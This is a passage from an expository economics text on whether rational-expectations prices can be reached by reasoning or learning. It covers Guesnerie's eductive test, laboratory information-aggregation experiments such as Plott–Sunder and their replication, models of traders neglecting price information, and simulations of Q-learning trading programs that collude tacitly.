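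Guesnerie applies the test to Muth's farmers, who plant before they know the price. The price is again *a* + *b* × expected price, with a negative *b*. Bao and Duffy (2016), in *Adaptive versus eductive learning*, use the numbers *a* = 60 and *b* = −0.5, for which the equilibrium price is 40. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Expected prices can't be negative, so the price can't be above 60.
2. Everybody knows this, so nobody expects more than 60, and the price can't be below 60 − 0.5 × 60 = 30.
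3. Everybody knows this too, so the price can't be above 60 − 0.5 × 30 = 45.
4. It therefore can't be below 37.5, and so on.

Each step halves the range of possible prices, until only 40 is left. In general, each step multiplies the range by the absolute value of *b*, so the reasoning works only if *b* is between −1 and 1. For the farmers, this means supply must respond less to the price than demand does.

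Now let *a* = 3 and *b* = −2, so the equilibrium price is 1. Suppose everybody first guesses 2. The price would then be 3 − 2 × 2 = −1. If everybody realises this and expects −1, the price would be 3 − 2 × (−1) = 5. The table compares these guesses with the forecasts of traders who see actual prices and average them, counting their first guess as one observation.

| | Guess after repeated reasoning | Average of the first guess and past prices |
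|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 |
| Step 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Step 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Step 3 | −7 | 1 |
| Step 4 | 17 | 1 |

Each round of reasoning doubles the distance from the equilibrium. If prices can't be negative, the guesses end up alternating between 0 and 3, and the traders can't rule out any price in that range. The average reaches 1 at the second step and, without noise, stays there. This fits the earlier result that least-squares learning converges for any *b* below 1.

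Guesnerie finds a close connection between the two processes. Suppose traders move their forecast a fixed fraction of the way towards each new price. The equilibrium passes his test exactly when this learning converges for every fraction, including 1. With *b* = −2, it converges only if the fraction is below two thirds. Traders who reason instead of learning have no old forecast to limit the size of each revision.

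Some changes to the market make the equilibrium easier to reach by reasoning. Guesnerie shows that if half the farmers plant first and the others see how much, *b* only needs to be above −2, provided everyone starts with suitable bounds on the price. Bao and Duffy cite a result by Gaetano Gaballo that with only three forecasters, *b* only needs to be above −3. But everyone must also know *b*. Desgranges and Gauthier (2013) find that reasoning can leave several possible outcomes if most traders know how sensitive the market is to forecasts and the rest think it may be too sensitive.

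Guesnerie's assumptions are extreme, but the test may still help explain how real people behave. Bao and Duffy told their subjects the formula for the price and paid them for accurate forecasts. When *b* was −4 and the price depended on the average forecast of three people, most groups failed to reach the equilibrium within 50 periods, although averaging past prices would have taken them there. This didn't happen when people forecast alone. In markets where both reasoning and averaging should lead to the equilibrium, some groups reached it in the first period and others took many periods.

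### When the price carries private information

In the farmers' market, nobody learns anything from the price before acting. In 1999, Desgranges applied the test to an asset market with noise in which every trader has his own signal. *Eductively Stable Transmission of Information through Prices* (Desgranges and Guesnerie, 2004) reports his finding that the equilibrium passes only if the price reveals less about the payoff than a single trader's signal does.

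A version with a very large number of traders shows why. Their risk aversion, the variance of supply, and the precision of what everyone knows beforehand all equal 1. Each signal has precision *q* and an independent error. By the usual demand formula, a trader whose signal is one unit higher orders *q* more units, whatever he thinks the others are doing. The price therefore reveals the payoff plus noise, with precision *q*².

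But to interpret the price, he must also guess how many units the others cut from their orders when it rises by 1. Call this number *k*. If *k* is large, it takes very good news to raise the price, so a price rise should impress him more, and he should cut his own order less. The best number for him to cut is

1 + *q* + *q*² − *qk*.

This has the same form as the farmers' price equation, with −*q* in place of *b*. Traders can therefore reach the equilibrium by reasoning only if *q* is below 1, which is also when the price's precision, *q*², is below the signal's, *q*. If *q* is 0.5, they can work out that *k* is 1.17. If *q* is 2, the equilibrium *k* is 2.33, but a first guess of 2.5 leads to 2, then 3, 1 and 5.

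Less noise in supply also makes the price more informative and the reasoning less likely to lead traders to the equilibrium. As the noise approaches zero, the reasoning doesn't lead to any of the equilibria that come closest to Grossman's fully revealing price, even though Desgranges lets the traders know from the start that everybody's demand is linear and close to its equilibrium form. Heinemann studies the same question in *Rationalizability of Rational Expectations Equilibria on Asset Markets with Asymmetric Information*. Desgranges and Guesnerie report that in his market with finitely many traders, the reasoning again leads to the equilibrium only if the price is less precise than a trader's signal.

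Desgranges, Geoffard and Guesnerie (2003), in *Do Prices Transmit Rationally Expected Information?*, examine a market in which some traders know whether the payoff is high or low and the others don't. If an informed trader's orders in the two cases differ by five times the standard deviation of supply, their condition guarantees that fully rational traders reach the equilibrium when at most 20 percent or at least 80 percent of traders are informed. This is because the price reveals little when few traders are informed, and uninformed traders' mistakes hardly affect it when most are informed.

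Traders learn faster from a series of past prices when informed traders respond strongly to their information and supply varies little, because each price is then more informative. But the same conditions make it harder to work out what a price means before seeing any data.

Some fully revealing equilibria pass the test when there is no noise. The worked example with aligned tastes comes very close. Suppose many small traders replace uninformed trader 2. Whatever they believe about the state, together they spend between 1 and 2 on good *x*, and total spending on it is 3*p*. In state 1 the informed trader spends 1, so the price must be between 0.667 and 1. In state 2 he spends 2, so it must be between 1 and 1.333. A price of exactly 1 is possible in both states, but any other price reveals the state, even to a trader who has never heard of the price function. If the price is below 1, the small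 traders deduce that it is state 1 and together spend 1, which makes the price 0.667.

Desgranges and Guesnerie report that traders can always deduce the fully revealing equilibrium in a simple market of this type, where informed traders know the state for certain. In another example without noise, three groups of traders each receive one of two signals, and no group can be sure what the others received. That market also has a fully revealing equilibrium, but the traders can never deduce it.

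## Do prices in experimental markets reveal information?

In a laboratory market, the experimenter gives traders their signals and decides what each security pays, so he can calculate both the REE price and the price to expect if traders use only their own signals before trading begins. Outside the laboratory, no one can calculate the fully revealing price because no one knows everything that traders know.

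Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder ran the best-known experiments of this kind. In their 1982 study, some traders knew the state for certain. Plott and Sunder (1983), in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, report that after a few periods the 1982 markets achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade in every state. But the same people knew the state in every period, so the other traders might have learned by watching them instead of the price. Banks, in *Price-Conveyed Information vs. Observed Insider Behavior*, raised this objection and reran one of the markets to test it.

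### Clues that traders have to combine

In Plott and Sunder's later study (1988), no trader knew the state. If it was x, half the traders learned that it was not y and the other half that it was not z, so the two clues together identified the state. The experimenters used a random-number table to assign the clues, so traders couldn't learn by watching the same insiders each time.

The study had 11 markets, each with 8 or 12 students, who traded for between 7 and 23 periods. They called out bids and offers for securities that paid a dividend at the end of the period and then expired. Each trader knew only his own dividends. Plott and Sunder compared three designs:

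- one security that paid different traders different amounts
- one security that paid everybody the same
- three securities, one for each state, which paid only if that state occurred and paid different traders different amounts.

Two of the markets used three securities for nine periods and then switched to one.

The predictions are easiest to work out when everybody receives the same dividend. In one such market, the security paid 50 francs (the experimental currency) in state x, 240 in state y and 490 in state z, with probabilities of 35, 45 and 20 percent.

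Suppose the state is x. A trader who knows only that it isn't y expects a dividend of (0.35 × 50 + 0.20 × 490)/0.55 = 210. A trader who knows only that it isn't z expects (0.35 × 50 + 0.45 × 240)/0.80 = 157. Everybody has plenty of cash, so if traders ignore what the price reveals, the more optimistic ones bid it up to 210. That price is the unsophisticated equilibrium. The REE price is 50, the dividend in state x. Plott and Sunder also considered very cautious traders, who pay no more than the lowest dividend consistent with their clue.

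| State | Price if traders use only their own clues | Price with very cautious traders | REE price | Average price the last time this state occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 210 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| y | 317 | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| z | 317 | 240 | 490 | 489 |

State z is the best test because only there does the REE price differ from both of the others.

Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2020), in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, explain how traders could work out the state. In this market, somebody who knew that the state wasn't x would pay up to 317. If nobody buys at 250, nobody has that clue, so the state must be x. If somebody buys at 250 and somebody sells at 180, the state must be y, because only a trader with the clue "not x" would buy at 250 and only a trader with the clue "not z" would sell at 180.

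The traders needed some practice. In the five periods when the state was x, the average price was 100, 95, 50, 175 and 50.

### Three designs, two successes

Theory predicts the REE price in all three designs. The table shows how far actual prices were from each prediction, on average, in the last period of each state.

| Design | Distance from the REE price, in francs | Distance from the own-clue price, in francs |
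|---|---|---|
| One security, different dividends (8 markets) | 36 to 144 | 18 to 94 |
| One security, same dividends (3 markets) | 0, 5 and 27 | 136, 186 and 133 |
| Three securities (2 markets) | 13 and 71 | 82 and 159 |

When there was one security and traders received different dividends from it, the own-clue price was a better prediction than the REE price in seven of the eight markets. In one of these markets, the highest dividend in state y was 450 francs, so the REE price was 450. The last time state y occurred, the average price was only 291, although the traders had taken part in earlier markets. As a group, they also earned less in dividends that period than they would have without trading.

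When dividends differ, a high bid can come from a trader with a favourable clue or from one with a high dividend.

Traders can infer each other's clues more easily when there are three separate securities. A trader who knows that the state isn't x knows that the x security is worthless to everybody, so he can safely offer to sell it. In 12 of 18 periods, the first bid or offer was a trader's offer to sell a security that his clue showed was worthless. A random first move would have been such an offer about 20 percent of the time.

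Even in the unsuccessful design, the REE predicted the traders' profits better than either alternative did, and it was usually the best guide to who would buy. Plott and Sunder also tested simple trading rules, such as buying after a price rise, and found that none reliably beat buying and holding. So an outsider with only the price records might have concluded that these markets were efficient, although their prices were far from the REE.

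### A larger replication

The two successful designs accounted for only five markets. In all five, prices were closer to the REE than to the own-clue price. If each prediction had been equally likely to be closer in each market, the probability of this result would have been 1 in 32, or 3.1 percent, the significance level that Plott and Sunder report.

Corgnet and colleagues repeated these five markets four times each, with 144 students from Chapman University. They registered their plan in advance and kept the original dividends, clues and sequence of states. They chose an auctioneer who didn't know the REE prices.

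The REE no longer predicted prices best, as prices were significantly closer to the own-clue prediction (*p* = 0.048). The REE did better on some other measures, such as profits when everybody received the same dividend, which it predicted best. Students with experience from an earlier session did no better.

Corgnet and colleagues calculate that someone who initially gave the REE a 50 percent chance of predicting prices better than the own-clue model should have raised that to 95 percent after the original study, then lowered it to 0.2 percent after the replication.

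This calculation assumes that the effect, if it exists, is as large as it appeared in 1988, in which case the replication would almost certainly have detected it. If the effect were smaller, and each study had only a 50 percent chance of detecting it, the same two results would leave him 84 percent sure that it exists. But this second calculation treats the replication only as a failure to find the effect, when its prices favoured the rival prediction. So the 1988 study still shows that markets can combine scattered clues, but it no longer supports the view that markets with these two designs usually do.

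Corgnet and colleagues then tested a combination that Plott and Sunder had not, with three securities whose payoffs were the same for every trader. In all eight sessions, prices were closer to the REE than to either alternative. In four of these sessions, the z security paid 525 francs in state z, and its own-clue price was 262.5. Its average price rose from 230 the first time state z occurred to 510 the last time. But the x security, which was worthless in that last period, still sold for 63. In one of the eight sessions, prices were only slightly closer to the REE, at an average of 108 francs from it and 127 from the own-clue price.

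Many prediction markets, in which people bet on events such as elections, have the same two features. *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2022), the published version of the replication, concludes that one should expect markets to combine information only in limited circumstances.

### Split markets and costly clues

*Intermediaries and Information Aggregation in Fragmented Markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zhou, 2025) tests a harder version of the successful design. Traders with one clue were in one market and traders with the other clue were in a second, and neither group could see the other's prices. A third group had no clues but could trade in both markets. Each security paid 20 points if its state occurred and nothing otherwise.

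The participants were 216 students in Shanghai, in groups with either two or six of these go-betweens. With six, prices were closer to the REE than to the own-clue prediction throughout the 12 rounds, but with two, this was true only in the second half.

After trading, the students could name the state they thought had occurred. In the later rounds, the go-betweens were right 84 percent of the time when there were six of them and 95 percent when there were two. Guessing would have been right a third of the time, so they could only have learned the state from other people's trading. This supports the finding that markets with state securities and identical payoffs can work, although everybody had first practised for five rounds with access to both markets.

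Corgnet and colleagues list several other experiments, all variants of the design with one security and identical dividends, in which prices were far from the security's value. In three of these, by Huber, Angerer and Kirchler (2011), Page and Siemroth (2017), and Corgnet, Deck, DeSantis and Porter (2018), traders chose whether to buy information. Grossman and Stiglitz would expect some mispricing when information is costly, so these results would count against their theory only if prices revealed less than the cost of information can explain.

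### Do traders neglect what prices reveal?

The own-clue price is what one would expect if traders saw the price only as a cost. Eyster, Rabin and Vayanos (2017), in *Financial Markets where Traders Neglect the Informational Content of Prices*, build a model of such neglect, which they call "cursedness". A parameter *χ* measures how much each trader neglects. If *χ* is 0, he infers everything he can from the price, and if *χ* is 1, he infers nothing. In between, he maximises

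E[*u* | signal, price]^(1−*χ*) × E[*u* | signal]^*χ*.

With constant risk aversion and normal distributions, a trader's estimate of the payoff is then a weighted average of the estimates he would make with and without using the price. The equilibrium is an REE if every trader has *χ* = 0 and the unsophisticated equilibrium if every trader has *χ* = 1.

Four traders again have signals of 9, 12, 11 and 12 about a payoff with mean 10. As in the example of Grossman's model, the payoff and each signal's error have a variance of 1, but the net supply is now zero and the payoff has an additional random part, also with variance 1, that nobody can learn. The four signals together imply an expected payoff of 10.8, which is the REE price, and nobody trades. If all four traders completely ignore the information in the price, each moves his estimate only halfway from 10 to his own signal, and the market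 clears at 10.5. The trader with the 9 then sells 0.67 units, and the two traders with a 12 buy 0.33 each.

The price reacts too little to the news, so it tends to keep moving in the same direction. Neglect also produces a lot of trade, which rational traders would avoid under the no-trade theorem. Eyster and colleagues show that overconfidence, a common alternative explanation for heavy trading, has only a small effect in large markets, because an overconfident trader who reads the price correctly knows that it contains far more information than his own signal. The table uses their formulas and the variances above.

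| Number of traders | Average units per trader if all neglect the price | Average units per trader if each thinks his own signal is twice as precise as it is |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.0008 |

The two explanations also differ in what happens if somebody publishes all the signals. Traders who had merely neglected the price would then agree and stop trading. Overconfident traders would continue, because they would still disagree about whose signal was best.

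The replication is good evidence for neglect, since its prices were closer to the own-clue prediction. Corgnet, DeSantis and Porter (2015) also found that prices were more likely to match the REE when traders scored higher on a test of whether people stop to check their first answer. This could partly explain why the original study, whose traders were students from Chicago, Caltech and the Indian Institute of Management, produced prices closer to the REE than the replication did.

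But people don't always neglect prices. Choo and colleagues' go-betweens had no information of their own but usually identified the state. Corgnet and colleagues' students, all from one university, reached the REE in one design but not in the others. No fixed value of *χ* can explain both results. Neglect probably depends on how difficult the inference is. Eyster and colleagues mention a model by Vives and Yang that could allow for this. In that model, traders read the price imprecisely but can make an effort to read it better.

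Neglect also doesn't explain every failure. In four of Plott and Sunder's eight markets with one security and dividends that differed across traders, the price was closest to the one predicted for very cautious traders. A trader who doesn't know other people's dividends may be unable to interpret the price even when paying close attention to it.

### Trading programs that learn by trial and error

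Prices can also reveal too little because informed traders hold back. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulate markets in which the informed traders are computer programs. According to Yang (2025), a discussant of the paper, the programs repeatedly play a generalised version of Kyle's 1985 trading game. They choose quantities before seeing the price, which depends on the total of all orders.

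The programs use Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a score for every order it could place in each situation, based on the profits that followed. It usually places the order with the highest score but sometimes tries another.

Dou and colleagues find that the programs learn to earn more than competing traders would, even though they don't communicate and weren't designed to collude. They do this by trading cautiously on what they know, which makes prices less efficient.

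We can use Kyle's original model to estimate roughly how much information such caution could keep out of the price. If *N* informed traders compete, the price removes a fraction *N*/(*N* + 1) of the uncertainty about the asset's value, measured by its variance. That is 83 percent with five competing traders, but only 50 percent if the five act as one.

Dou and colleagues identify two ways this collusion arises. When there is little noise and many other investors don't respond to information, the programs learn to treat an unusual price as a sign that a rival has traded too aggressively, and respond by trading more aggressively. Collusion can also result from a learning bias that Dou and colleagues call "over-pruning". A program that learns by trial and error may stop using a good strategy after bad luck and then rarely try it again, so its low estimate of the strategy's value isn't corrected.

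These simulations test whether prices come to reflect informed traders' information, but not whether uninformed traders can learn to infer that information from prices. Traders in an REE take the price as given, whereas these programs learn that they can profit by moving it less.

### How much can a short session show?

Laboratory sessions last a few hours, and each state may occur only five or six times. Because traders need practice, Plott and Sunder and the replication judged equilibrium prices in each market by only three periods, the last occurrence of each state. Traders who haven't reached the REE by then may be learning slowly or not at all. If feedback were as strong as in the slowest of the earlier learning models, a 20-period session would seem to show that learning fails, even though it eventually succeeds.

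A success is more informative, because it shows that people can reach an REE without anyone telling them the price function. But this is easier in the laboratory than in most real markets, because the same three states recur with the same dividends and traders learn the true state after every period.

Traders also see many prices within a period, whereas an REE is defined with only one. In the later rounds of Choo and colleagues' experiment, the gap between actual and REE prices shrank by about 35 percent every 30 seconds with six go-betweens and 26 percent with two, but the difference between these rates was not statistically significant. Traders could therefore learn from early trades at the wrong prices, much as they learn from the first round in Dubey and colleagues' game.

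The clues in these experiments are also nonexclusive. In a market with 12 traders, about six have each clue, so no single trader can keep it out of the price by staying silent or bidding misleadingly. The successful sessions therefore provide little evidence about markets where each trader knows something nobody else does.
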